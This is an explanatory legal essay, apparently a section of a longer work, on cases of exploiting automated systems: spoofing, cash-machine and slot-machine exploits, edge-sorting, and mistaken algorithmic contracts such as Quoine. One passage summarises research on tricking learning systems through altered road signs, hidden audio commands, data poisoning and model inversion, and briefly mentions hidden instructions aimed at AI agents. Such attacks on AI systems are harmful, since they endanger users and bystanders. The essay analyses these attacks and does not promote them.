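Prosecutors then turned to bank traders who entered their orders by hand. In *United States of America v. Cedric Chanu and James Vorley* (2022), the Seventh Circuit, which had upheld Coscia's conviction, ruled that two precious-metals traders had committed fraud by spoofing, although there was no special program to serve as evidence of their intentions. It took the same view in *United States v. Pacilio* (2023), finding the deception in the difference between what the public takes an order to mean and the trader's private plan to cancel it.

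In *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025), the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions of three more precious-metals traders, Smith, Michael Nowak and Christopher Jordan, who had all worked at JPMorgan. In 100 episodes that an expert examined, other traders filled 79.11 per cent of the contracts in Smith's genuine orders and 0.18 per cent of those in his orders on the other side. Nowak's figures were similar. Former colleagues testified that both men spoofed regularly, and one recalled Nowak coaching him before a compliance review to remember that they had intended to trade every order. Jordan admitted to the FBI that he had spoofed, partly "to outperform the algorithms". So a person trading with a mouse can spoof a program without having a faster machine.

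Smith and Nowak argued that their intention to cancel was conditional because they meant to cancel only if their genuine order was filled first. The court rejected this argument because spoofing works by keeping the false orders open until the genuine one is filled. The jury had also found that the two traders intended to cancel unconditionally.

All three men also argued that they had not committed fraud, because the people who traded with them received exactly the contracts they had agreed to buy or sell, at the agreed price. On this view, a spoofer resembles a negotiator who bluffs about how badly they want a deal, which US courts do not treat as fraud. The court gave two answers. First, the Supreme Court had just held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that using a material misstatement to trick someone into a contract can be fraud even without economic loss. Second, a bluff is directed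 at the other negotiator, whereas a spoofer deceives the whole market, whose prices everyone relies on. The second answer is better here because it explains why a lie about supply and demand is worse in an order book than in a private negotiation.

The government failed in *Radley* and won only a partial victory against Smith and Nowak. The jury in their trial deliberated for a week, reported a deadlock, and eventually acquitted both men of conspiracy but convicted them of the other charges. Prosecutors then dropped the conspiracy charge against Jordan.

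### Mingran Wang and thinly traded shares

In June 2026 Mingran Wang, a Californian day trader who also ran a small hedge fund, pleaded guilty to securities fraud. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, prosecutors counted more than 3,000 instances of spoofing between October 2021 and November 2024, and Wang agreed to forfeit more than $1.3 million. He faced up to five years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for 30 September 2026. He had traded more than 150 American Depositary Receipts, US-traded certificates that represent shares in foreign companies. Because these are securities, not futures, prosecutors relied on a general law against securities fraud instead of the spoofing statute used against Coscia.

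A complaint by the SEC (2026), which regulates US securities markets, describes two days of trading in the receipts of Mabuchi Motor, a Japanese company. On 23 January 2023, Wang placed a series of orders to sell 100 shares at falling prices, cancelling each after three or four seconds. In less than half a minute, the lowest offer in the market fell from $7.38 to $7.04. He left a last sell order open and, through his wife's account at another broker, bought 4,400 shares at about $6.87, halfway between the best bid and the best offer. The next day he used buy orders to push the price up and sold all 4,400 at $7.15 or slightly more, for a profit of about $1,270. Wang was on one side of every trade in the receipts on both days.

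His notes left little doubt about his intentions. He wrote that the "most important thing is to hide", listed ways of randomising his trades, and rehearsed excuses in case anyone asked.

The SEC does not say that Wang was exploiting automated market makers, as the Norwegians had done, and it names no market maker, algorithm or other counterparty. But its figures suggest that a machine was involved. Wang never placed an order at $7.04, so somebody else must have followed him down to that price, and did so within seconds. Whoever traded with him also sold thousands of shares at the midpoint of a price range that he had just shifted, which a careful human would be unlikely to do in a share that hardly anyone trades. This is only an inference, and the charge did not depend on it, because prosecutors had to show that Wang deceived the market, whether the other traders were people or programs.

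### Whether spoofing harms anyone except fast traders

The losses that witnesses described at Coscia's trial fell on sophisticated firms. The trading firm Citadel lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, Teza Technologies lost $10,000 in an hour, and XTX Markets "probably lost low hundreds of thousands of dollars". Fox and colleagues say the direct losers are usually high-frequency market makers and conclude that spoofing raises no serious fairness problem. They still want it banned because of how market makers respond to it.

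Market makers treat large orders as a warning that better-informed traders may be active. Fake large orders make this warning less reliable, so market makers lose more often to those traders. Market makers protect themselves by widening the spread, so ordinary investors pay more to trade. Higher trading costs also discourage the research that keeps prices accurate.

Williams and Skrzypacz (2021), in *Spoofing in Equilibrium*, use a mathematical model to show why market makers may not learn to ignore suspicious orders, which allows spoofing to keep working. In their model, a trader can place an order, cancel it and then trade in the opposite direction. The market maker knows that some traders do this, but cannot tell them from traders who cancelled because their plans changed.

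Suppose a share is worth either $90 or $110 with equal probability, so the market maker values it at $100. Some honest sellers know the true value, so a sell order is mild evidence that the value is low. If every cancelled sell order came from an honest seller, the market maker might lower the estimate to $98. If half came from spoofers who know nothing about the share, the right estimate would be $99. So even a market maker who allows for spoofing perfectly lowers the price, which benefits a spoofer who wants to buy. The effect would disappear only if nobody cancelled for honest reasons.

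In the full model, spoofing makes prices less accurate and more volatile and widens spreads. Williams and Skrzypacz conclude that warning market makers about spoofing is not enough and that penalties can help. They also find that honest high-frequency traders, by constantly cancelling orders, make fake orders look less suspicious and so unintentionally help spoofers.

Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, tested these predictions on 127 Canadian shares, using data from 2010 and 2011 that identified each trader by a code. They counted an order as spoofing only if it met six conditions. For example, it had to be larger than the same trader's order on the other side, and the trader had to cancel it within a second of the smaller order being filled or withdrawn. They found an average of 128 attempts per share per day, five of them successful.

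Spoofers may prefer volatile shares, so a correlation between spoofing and volatility would not show that spoofing causes volatility. The researchers therefore used the SEC's announcements of manipulation cases. In the five days after an announcement, spoofing fell in Canadian shares that also trade in the US, compared with shares that trade only in Canada. Using this difference, they estimated that spoofing raises volatility and trading costs and makes prices less accurate. The estimate assumes that the announcements affected markets only through their effect on spoofing. If the announcements also deterred other kinds of manipulation, the estimated harm from spoofing includes some of the harm from those other kinds.

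Large investors complain that high-frequency firms detect their orders and jump ahead of them, buying first and selling to them at a higher price. *The (Questionable) Legality of High-Speed "Pinging" and "Front Running"* (Scopino, 2015) describes firms that send out tiny orders to detect large ones. The energy trader John Arnold, quoted on the traders' website Daily Speculations, defends spoofing as a punishment for this front-running. A program that jumps ahead of a fake order leaves its owner with an unwanted position, which gives the owner a reason to jump ahead less often. Arnold adds that spoofing is profitable only because front-running exists.

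Arnold is right that spoofing makes it riskier to trade on other people's visible orders, but his last claim is too strong. In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, the market maker does not front-run anyone and only tries to avoid selling too low or buying too high, yet spoofing is still profitable. A spoofer can't target only predatory programs, because defensive ones read the same order book. The Canadian evidence also points to a net harm, but it does not fully refute Arnold's argument because it measures the cost of individual trades, while front-running mainly hurts investors who spread a large order over hours or days. Spoofing could make ordinary trades more expensive and still help those investors hide from front-runners.

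### What separates Coscia from the Norwegian traders

Coscia and the Norwegian traders Larsen and Veiby all placed orders purely to make other people's programs change their prices, and then traded at the new prices. Coscia meant to cancel his price-moving orders, while Larsen and Veiby meant theirs to be executed and bought every share they appeared to want. Larsen and Veiby were therefore not spoofers under the US statute, which requires an intent to cancel the order before execution.

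Timber Hill's robot reacted to completed trades, so cancelled orders would not have affected it. The programs that Coscia faced reacted to orders, so he did not need to complete the large trades. The difference between his methods and those of the traders who exploited Timber Hill's robot therefore reflects their characters less than it seems to.

Risk alone does not explain the difference either, although the Norwegian majority gave it some weight. The Norwegian traders took a risk, but each purchase they made to move the price was tiny. Coscia's large orders rarely traded, but any that did could have been very expensive for him.

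A better reason to treat the two cases differently is that Coscia gave the market false information and the Norwegians did not. When the Norwegians paid 101 kroner for ten shares, the trade was real. Others could misread the reason for it, but a sensible program would barely have reacted to so small a trade. Coscia's large orders falsely indicated that someone wanted to buy or sell a great deal, and sensible programs had good reason to believe them. Timber Hill could fix its robot, but Coscia's victims had no comparable repair, because ignoring large orders would have meant losing useful information about genuine demand. His method therefore made large orders a less reliable source of information for all traders, whereas the Norwegians' method mostly depended on one company's mistake.

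So the difference justifies punishing Coscia more severely, but it doesn't make the Norwegians' method lawful in the US. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, one of the provisions the SEC used against Wang, prohibits a series of transactions that raises or lowers a share's price "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others". Fox and colleagues doubt that this covers spoofing, because a cancelled order is not a transaction. The Norwegians' small purchases were transactions that raised the price, and their purpose was to make Timber Hill buy at that price, so the provision's literal wording fits their method better than it fits spoofing.

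US regulators object to such purchases, at least when traders combine them with spoofing. In April 2026 the SEC sued Harsh Patel, a day trader in Puerto Rico, over more than a thousand episodes that allegedly earned him over $5 million. According to FX News Group's *SEC brings market manipulation charges against day trader*, the SEC alleges that he first made many small purchases that drove a share's price up within minutes, much as the Norwegians had done, and then placed buy orders that he did not mean to execute. Because the complaint combines the two methods, the case may not settle whether the purchases would have been illegal on their own.

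## Whether a machine can be deceived or give permission

Spoofers mislead everyone who reads the order book, but nobody else is watching when someone exploits a cash machine or a slot machine. The prosecutor has to show that the exploiter wronged the machine's owner, and the traditional charges of fraud and theft are both difficult to apply. Fraud requires a victim who was deceived, and a machine has no beliefs, so it cannot be deceived. Theft requires that the owner did not consent, but the owner arguably consented by installing a machine that hands over money.

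Courts and lawmakers have closed much of this gap, but some of their solutions protect the owner of a badly built machine far better than others do.

### Lying to a machine

In *Davies v Flackett* (1973), two English judges accepted that nobody can deceive a machine because it has no mind, though they left room for a different answer under the Theft Acts. Parliament settled the point for criminal cases in the Fraud Act 2006, under which a person can make a false representation to a device that responds without human involvement, such as a chip-and-PIN terminal. The crime is complete even if nobody believes the representation.

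Civil claims are harder, because the claimant must have relied on the lie. Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* describes a claim by Renault against Fleetpro, a company that ran a discount scheme for airline pilots and their families. Fleetpro placed 217 orders through the scheme in ten months, and Renault said Fleetpro had abused it. The judge agreed that a lie told to a computer can be deceit, but rejected the claim because Renault had profited from the abuse.

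Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, lost a much larger case in England's Commercial Court, *Skatteforvaltningen (the Danish Customs and Tax Administration) v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025). As the law firm Dechert explains in *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), traders sold shares just before a dividend and delivered them afterwards, which made it unclear who had owned them when the company paid. Both sides could then claim a refund of tax the company had withheld only once. SKAT paid 4,170 claims totalling about £1.4 billion.

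Under English law, a computer system can itself rely on a statement if its designers assumed that whoever supplied the information would tell the truth. SKAT had no evidence that its system's designers had assumed this. The system paid whenever a form was complete, and the employee who processed the claims did not have to assess them. The judge called the controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent" and found that they, not any lie, had caused the payments. The Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027.

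On this reasoning, the fewer checks a system makes, the harder it is for its owner to prove deception. That gives owners a reason to install checks, but a tax office that wrote down its assumption of honesty would also be better placed to prove deception than one that made the same assumption without recording it. Dechert warns that companies using AI systems they cannot explain may also find deception hard to prove in court.

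German lawmakers avoided the question of what a machine believes by creating a separate crime of computer fraud in 1986. In a 2016 decision published by HRRS, an online journal of criminal law, Germany's Federal Court of Justice limited this crime to acts that would be fraud if a person stood in the machine's place. Much then depends on how careful that imaginary person is. Someone who read the Danish forms would probably have believed them, but a person who only checked that each box was filled in, as SKAT's system did, would not have formed a belief.

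### The offline cash machine and two theories of permission

Consent was the issue in *Kennison v Daire*, which the High Court of Australia decided in 1986. The law professor James Grimmelmann quotes the judgment in The Laboratorium's *Computer Crime Law Goes to the Casino* (2013). Kennison had closed his account at the Savings Bank of South Australia but kept the card, and he used it to take A$200 from a cash machine in Adelaide. The machine was offline and could not check accounts, and the bank had programmed it to pay up to A$200 when offline to anyone with a card and the matching PIN.

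Kennison, charged with larceny, argued that the bank had consented by programming the machine to pay him. The court upheld his conviction. It held that the machine "could not give the bank's consent in fact" and that no legal principle required treating the machine as a person with authority to consent. The judges thought it unrealistic to suppose that the bank agreed to pay people who had closed their accounts.

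Kennison's defence assumes that an owner permits whatever the machine allows. This theory is attractive because users can find out what is permitted by trying it, and because whoever chose a bad program bears the loss. Defenders of smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer assets on a blockchain, make a similar argument. But as Grimmelmann points out, in every disputed case the defendant did get the machine to do something. If that were enough for permission, nobody could ever exceed their permission, and a thief who guessed a password would have the owner's consent once the computer accepted it.

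The rival theory is that an owner permits only what the owner would accept. This explains Kennison's conviction, but taken literally, it lets owners withdraw permission after losing money. Casinos regret letting card counters play blackjack, yet counting cards is illegal only if the player uses a device. Grimmelmann therefore asks what a reasonable person in the user's position would have thought the owner allowed. Kennison knew that he had no account, that people use cash machines to withdraw their own money, and that a bank clerk who could see the facts would have refused him.

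This version is the most defensible, because the owner's wishes count only as far as a user could recognise them, but it is hard to apply. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, considers guessing a password unauthorised but guessing an unlisted web address authorised. Grimmelmann notes that a user might type the same string of characters in both cases, once into a password box and once into the address bar. The difference is a custom about what password boxes mean, which programmers know better than most users.

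New South Wales has since made permission part of its legal definition of deception, which includes causing a machine to make "a response that the person is not authorised to cause it to make". The courts applied this wording to a man named Moore, whose bank, St George, let him withdraw about A$2 million he did not have. He spent five months in prison before an appeal court quashed his convictions in 2016. According to Stacks Law Firm's *Was the man who made a bank withdrawal of $2 million he didn't have guilty of a crime?*, the outcome depended on whether the terms of his account authorised the withdrawals. Gregoire and Nedim report that Justice Leeming saw nothing "covert" in the withdrawals, since the bank had recorded each one as a loan, charged interest and posted him statements. Moore therefore owed the bank an ordinary debt, whereas Kennison had no account to which his bank could charge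 the $200.

### A slot machine and an illegal copy of its program

In 1994 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a man who had only pressed a slot machine's buttons. According to BGH (1994), he had illegally bought a copy of the program that ran the machine. He took it on a portable computer to a pub in Donauwörth and played several games to work out what point the program had reached. From then on he knew when to press the "risk" button, which either multiplies a player's winnings or wipes them out, and he won 105 marks.

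A local court fined him 2,100 marks for misusing a trade secret. Prosecutors also wanted a conviction for computer fraud, but the regional courts disagreed about whether this was possible, and even the federal prosecutor general argued that it was not.

The Federal Court of Justice held that it was. The statute covers anyone who influences a computer's processing without authority. The man had operated the machine correctly, but he had influenced the result by removing the risk of loss. Because the statute protects the owner's property, authority depends on the owner's wishes, as long as they have reasonable grounds and others can recognise them. Nobody could suppose that an owner would agree to play against someone using an illegal copy of the program. The judges compared the copy to a key for something that the manufacturer had deliberately encrypted.

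They added that the owner does bear the risk of players who rely purely on mental ability or unusual skill, so a player who works out a weakness unaided has a much better defence. A collection of rulings from TU Dresden includes a case, reported in 2015, in which a court found no computer fraud by players who had emptied a slot machine through formally correct play that exploited its existing flaws. It also includes a 2007 ruling from Braunschweig that a driver who uses a defect in an automatic petrol station to fill up for free can be guilty. Both cases involved an existing fault, but perhaps they differ because everyone knows petrol costs money, whereas a gambler plays against the owner and is supposed to try to win.

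### The video poker fault

John Kane found his weakness unaided, by playing enormous amounts of video poker in Las Vegas. In 2009 he noticed a fault in a machine called the Game King. Orrick's *Let the Chips Fall Where They May* (2013), an article by a law firm, describes how he used it:

1. He played at the lowest stake, $1, until he had a large win, for example $820.
2. He switched to a different poker game on the same machine and played until he won any amount.
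3. He put in more cash and raised the stake to $10.
4. He went back to the $820 win, which the machine now recalculated as $8,200, and cashed out.

The trick worked only with a feature called Double Up. Most casinos left it off, but staff would turn it on for any customer who asked. Kane and his friend Andre Nestor took hundreds of thousands of dollars from casinos in Nevada and Pennsylvania.

Federal prosecutors charged them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It punishes anyone who, with intent to defraud, accesses a protected computer "without authorization, or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains something of value. Kerr explains in *Magistrate Judge Concludes That Fraud Scheme Using Video Poker Machine Falls Outside ...* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2012) that prosecutors chose a hacking law because the usual federal charge, wire fraud, requires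 a communication that crosses state lines, and here everything had happened in one room.

A magistrate judge recommended dismissing the hacking charges, partly because he thought a poker machine with no connection to the outside world was not a "protected computer". He also accepted something close to Kennison's theory, reasoning that software enforces the rules in video poker as a dealer does at a card table, so it should have blocked any move that broke them. He relied on *United States v. Nosal* (2012), where a federal appeals court held that the Act does not regulate how people use information they are allowed to access. Prosecutors dropped those charges before the trial judge ruled on them, and in November 2013 the court dismissed the rest of the case at their request.

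Kerr objected that if access is authorised whenever the software allows it, nobody can ever break the Act. He cited *United States v. Morris* (1991), where an appeals court found access unauthorised because the defendant had used a command in a way contrary to its "intended function". He still tentatively agreed with the magistrate's result, because the Act requires both unauthorised access and a fraud, and prosecutors were treating the fraud as proof of the access. He also reasoned that the Act protects computers and their data, while Kane was after money.

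Kerr's reasoning is more persuasive than the magistrate's because it doesn't require the casino to have consented. Kane may have taken money without permission and still not have been a hacker. His case on consent itself was weak. Grimmelmann notes that in poker you can't change the stakes after winning the hand. He adds that this game existed only on the Game King, so perhaps that was how it worked, and that poker players are expected to exploit an opponent's mistakes ruthlessly. But the first time the fault paid Kane, he recognised it as an error and told a casino employee, who thought he was joking. He could hardly have believed afterwards that the casino meant to offer those jackpots.

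### What Van Buren left open

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court took the same narrow view of the Act as *Nosal*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person does so only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Justice Barrett described the test as whether the gates are up or down. A person who goes through an open gate for an improper reason commits no crime under the Act. She observed that, on a broader reading, an employee who sends a private email from a work computer could be a criminal.

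This removes much of the second theory from US hacking law, because an owner's objection to how someone uses a system no longer turns permitted access into a crime under the Act. But the court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and written policies can count too. If words count, an owner could close a gate by sending a letter. Grimmelmann had argued years earlier that words would often be clearer than code. For example, the classified-advertising site Craigslist wrote to a company called 3Taps and clearly told it to stop copying listings.

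*Van Buren* is also of little help with software faults, because a fault often leaves a gate up when its owner meant it to be down. The prosecutors in Kane's case had argued that players were not supposed to be able to reopen hands they had already played. The gate was up for Kane if a court looks at what the programmers built, but down if it looks at what they intended, as the *Morris* court did. The first reading fits *Van Buren* better, since the point of that decision was to give users a clear rule. The owner's unspoken wishes still matter outside the Act, under state theft law, federal fraud law and contract law.

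### Edge-sorting and the casino's dealers

Two cases involving the professional gambler Phil Ivey show how contract and gambling law treat an exploiter when the weak point is a person instead of a program. In 2012 Ivey and his partner, Cheung Yin Sun, won about £7.7 million at Crockfords, a London casino, playing punto banco, a form of baccarat. The pattern on the backs of the cards was slightly uneven, so the two long edges looked different. Sun pretended to be superstitious and asked the dealer to turn the "lucky" cards around. This left the most valuable cards pointing the opposite way from the rest, so when the casino reused the cards, Ivey could tell before betting whether the first card was a good one.

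Crockfords refused to pay and Ivey sued. He lost in the UK Supreme Court in 2017 because his contract with the casino contained an implied promise not to cheat. The trial judge had accepted that Ivey sincerely believed his technique was legitimate, but the Supreme Court held that this made no difference. Punto banco depends on neither side knowing the next card, and Ivey had in effect arranged the deck himself by getting the dealer to do it.

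In New Jersey, Ivey and Sun had used the same method to win $9.6 million from the Borgata casino. They also asked for an automatic shuffler there, which kept the cards pointing the same way. A federal court rejected the casino's fraud claim in 2016 but found a breach of contract, because turning the cards so that only the players could identify them amounted to marking them, which state gambling law forbids. The court ordered Ivey and Sun to repay about $10 million, and the parties later settled.

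Kane also needed the casino's staff to turn on Double Up. He asked for a feature that the casino offered, whereas Ivey and Sun gave the dealer a false reason for an unusual request, which makes Ivey's conduct look worse. Ivey's conduct was milder in another respect, because he had better odds but still had to bet on uncertain hands, while Kane raised the stake on a hand he had already won and collected ten times the original jackpot. A casino suing Kane for breach of contract could have used the English court's reasoning, since changing the stake after seeing the cards defeats the purpose of the game as thoroughly as Ivey's conduct did.

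### Tricking a system that learns

Kane's fault was a mistake in code that its manufacturer could find and repair. A system that learns from examples can go wrong without any such mistake. Researchers have shown that changing a few pixels in a picture can make an image-recognition program mislabel it, and that stickers on a road sign can make a driverless car's program misread the sign. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, ask whether people who do this are hackers, and apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to five invented cases:

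- A violent man places a television advert containing a sound that means nothing to people but makes his ex-partner's voice assistant publish her location.
- The founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a rival's plant so that the rival's cars read them as speed-limit signs, and someone is injured in a crash.
- A shoplifter wears make-up that makes a shop's facial-recognition system take her for someone else, although she looks like herself to the staff.
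- Teenagers send a lender's credit-scoring model thousands of skateboarding pictures labelled "risk averse". One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults.
- An employee reconstructs patients' personal data by repeatedly querying a medical model that was trained on it.

They find plausible arguments for and against applying the Act to each case. The sound in the advert could be a "command" transmitted to a computer, and the altered stop sign could be "information". If the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software, the Act would almost certainly apply. But nobody in these cases got past a security barrier. The voice assistant was built to respond to sounds, and the teenagers followed the lender's own rules, much as Kane followed the machine's. It is similarly unclear whether the Act covers hidden instructions written for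 AI agents.

Calo and colleagues worry that a court that convicts the founder will find it hard to acquit someone who wears make-up only to avoid surveillance, since both give a camera misleading input. This worry seems somewhat overstated. Tampering with road signs and shoplifting are crimes however a computer reacts, so prosecutors rarely need hacking law to tell a dangerous trick from a harmless one. *Van Buren* has also made convictions for such tricks less likely, because the Supreme Court read the Act's definitions of damage and loss as concerned with technological harm, such as corrupted files, and a car crash doesn't easily fit that reading. The teenagers may now face the greatest legal risk of the five, because they corrupted the lender's data.

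The essay is more convincing on security research. The Act has no exemption for people who trick a system to find its weaknesses, and a company could threaten them with a lawsuit to avoid embarrassment. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge researchers acting in good faith, but that policy does not stop private companies from suing.

Calo and colleagues also want to hold makers responsible for systems that are too easy to trick. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, already acts against companies whose products are too easy to break into. If tricking a system does not count as hacking, companies might conclude that they need not guard against it. The researchers admit that wanting a narrow definition of hacking for prosecutors and a broad one for manufacturers may look inconsistent. They answer that the agency could treat poor resistance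 to known tricks as an unfair practice without calling the tricks hacking. They do not specify how much resistance the agency should require.

Such a duty makes the most sense where someone other than the owner gets hurt, like the person injured by the rival's car. Timber Hill and the casinos lost their own money, so they had good reason to repair their machines without a regulator. The Game King's manufacturer sent a warning and then a corrected program soon after investigators reproduced Kane's trick.

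## Contracts that a program makes by mistake

A company that loses money through a faulty program usually wants the money back more than it wants anyone punished. If the money changed hands under a contract, the company must show that the contract does not bind it, and its own mistake is not normally enough. Contract law mostly holds people to what they appeared to agree to, because nobody could rely on an agreement if the other side could escape it by pointing to a private error.

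The exception is unilateral mistake. If the buyer knew that the seller had typed the wrong price, undoing the sale does not defeat any reasonable expectation of getting the goods at that price.

### What the other party has to know

A mistake that the other party knew about releases someone from a contract only if it concerns a term of the contract, not merely a reason for making it. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats from a farmer after receiving a sample, then refused them because he had wanted old oats and these were new. The English judges held that the sale would bind the trainer even if the farmer knew he expected old oats, unless the farmer also knew that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied the same rule to contracts between two programs.

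Singapore recognises two versions of the doctrine. At common law, a contract is void if the other party actually knew of the mistake, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably, for example through sharp practice. English courts probably do not recognise the second version.

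A court applied the common-law version to a dispute over printers. In January 2003 an employee of the online shop Digilandmall mistakenly uploaded a training template to its website, which cut the price of a laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66. According to *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity*, an article on the case, 784 people ordered more than 4,000 printers before the shop corrected the price. Six friends ordered 1,606 of them, worth about S$6.2 million at the proper price, for about S$106,000. The shop's system confirmed their orders automatically within minutes.

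The friends sued when the shop refused to deliver. They lost in the Singapore High Court, in *Chwee Kin Keong and others v. Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), and again on appeal. They had looked up the printer's market price online before ordering, so they could hardly claim to have thought S$66 was the genuine price. A program handled the sale for the shop, but the buyers were people, and their searches were evidence of what they knew. A court has no such evidence when programs make the contract on both sides.

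### How ether sold for 250 times its price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market maker, responsible for about 98 per cent of the market-making trades. B2C2, an English company, traded there with a program that its director Maxime Boonen had designed. In April 2017 a small oversight led to a series of strange trades in ether, which customers could buy with bitcoin:

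1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for ether.
2. The order book gradually emptied over six days.
3. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software used the order book to estimate what it would cost to buy that ether back. On 19 April the few remaining orders made the cost look enormous, so the software concluded that the customers might not be able to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
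4. B2C2's program normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders in the book. Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case there were too few orders to read. The program now offered ether at about that price, and Quoine's software accepted.

The market price of one ether was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. The two customers did not have that many bitcoin, so their balances went negative.

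Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". The company pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine had not given users enough notice of this statement to make it part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the customers had traded by mistake.

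### The majority and the programmer's purpose

The court rejected that argument by four votes to one. Chief Justice Menon, writing for the majority, began with the parties' choice to trade through deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Nobody knew in advance that these trades would happen. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face and ask whether they would have agreed to the price. Menon thought this artificial, because the traders had committed themselves to whatever their programs did and had not reserved a right to check each trade.

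Under Menon's test, a court instead asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and whether the programmer was trying to take advantage of this. The relevant period runs from when the program is written to when the programs make the contract. Someone who learns of a counterparty's mistake during that time and leaves the program running to profit from it is therefore not protected by their earlier ignorance.

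Boonen passed this test. The trial judge accepted that he added the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. Boonen thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered customers who traded with borrowed money. The majority did not count his email against him, because he sent it after the trades. They added that a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown would not have reacted that way.

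The majority also had a separate reason for rejecting the common-law argument, which applied regardless of what Boonen knew. The customers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, but not about a term of the contract. Both programs had arrived at the price exactly as their designers intended.

This second reason could excuse almost anyone who profits from a faulty deterministic program, because such a program always charges the price that its code and data produce, as Digilandmall's website did. The best distinction is that somebody at Digilandmall entered a price the shop never meant to charge, whereas nobody at Quoine entered a wrong price. Many faults fall between these two, such as the missing price limit at UBS that the day trader Larsen said he profited from.

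### Lord Mance and the honest trader

Lord Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that the mistake did not concern a term, but he would have undone the trades in equity. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction. In his view, a reasonable trader who knew about the trades and the state of the market could only have thought that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen had said the same. Boonen testified that he had at first wondered whether something incredible had happened in the market. Mance replied that B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen would have seen almost immediately that nothing like that had happened.

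Mance objected that the majority's rule ignores the circumstances of the actual trade. A programmer cannot foresee a particular breakdown and can usually imagine some honest reason for a strange price. Mance also thought that Quoine's carelessness should not decide the case, because B2C2's windfall would have been just as undeserved if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the market-making program.

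The majority's concern for certainty has some merit. A market maker that sells on one exchange often buys on another immediately, and cancelling one trade leaves it stuck with the other. B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin elsewhere before Quoine reversed the trades. But Mance would have undone a trade only where this harmed neither the other party nor outsiders, and B2C2 did not argue that its resales should prevent a reversal. His test would also leave most bargains in place. A trader who buys at half price during a crash may reasonably think the seller panicked, but nobody could think that about a price 250 times too high.

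The majority's rule applies to a programmer who set out to profit from other people's mistakes. Mance would also make an innocent party return a windfall. Mance's result seems better on these facts, since Quoine could reverse the trades with little harm to anyone. The majority's rule also gives programmers some reason not to think carefully about when their fallback prices would apply, although they remain responsible for what they should have known.

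### The UN model law

The UN's trade law commission adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 for states to copy into their own legislation (UNCITRAL, 2025). Much of it removes doubts about whether automated contracts are valid. Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's actions are treated as the actions of the person using it, even if the outcome was unexpected.

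Article 8 limits what the other party can do with an unexpected action. The other party cannot rely on it if both of these conditions hold:

- The system's user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

UNCITRAL wrote this rule mainly for AI systems whose output is hard to predict, but it also covers programming errors and interference by outsiders. It protects the user more than the *Quoine* majority did, because it can apply even if the mistake doesn't concern a term of the contract and nobody tried to exploit it. But the parties can agree to a different rule, and a court might treat Quoine's clause on irreversible orders as such an agreement.

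Article 8 would not clearly have decided *Quoine* anyway, because it does not specify when the other party must have known. B2C2 knew nothing during the trades but did by the next morning, well before it sued for the bitcoin. The drafters considered a separate rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to look at how someone had designed the system and the circumstances in which they put it into operation, much as the majority did. The drafters left the matter to judges.

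States can leave out article 8 when they enact the model law, so a list of adopting countries would not show where the rule applies. Adoption can also be slow. More than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce by 2024, but it dates from 1996. Canada has adopted none of the commission's model laws since the first, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

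The Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (2025) has similar rules on automated contracting, and the Secretariat has offered to help member countries legislate. UNCITRAL (2026) is consolidating the 2024 text with five others on electronic commerce. Businesses can also settle the question by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May 2026.

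### US rules on electronic agents

The US has had rules for such contracts since 1999, when a body that drafts model legislation for the states completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Every state except New York has enacted it. The Act calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", a term that includes much simpler systems than today's AI agents. Two electronic agents can make a binding contract even if no human knows about it.

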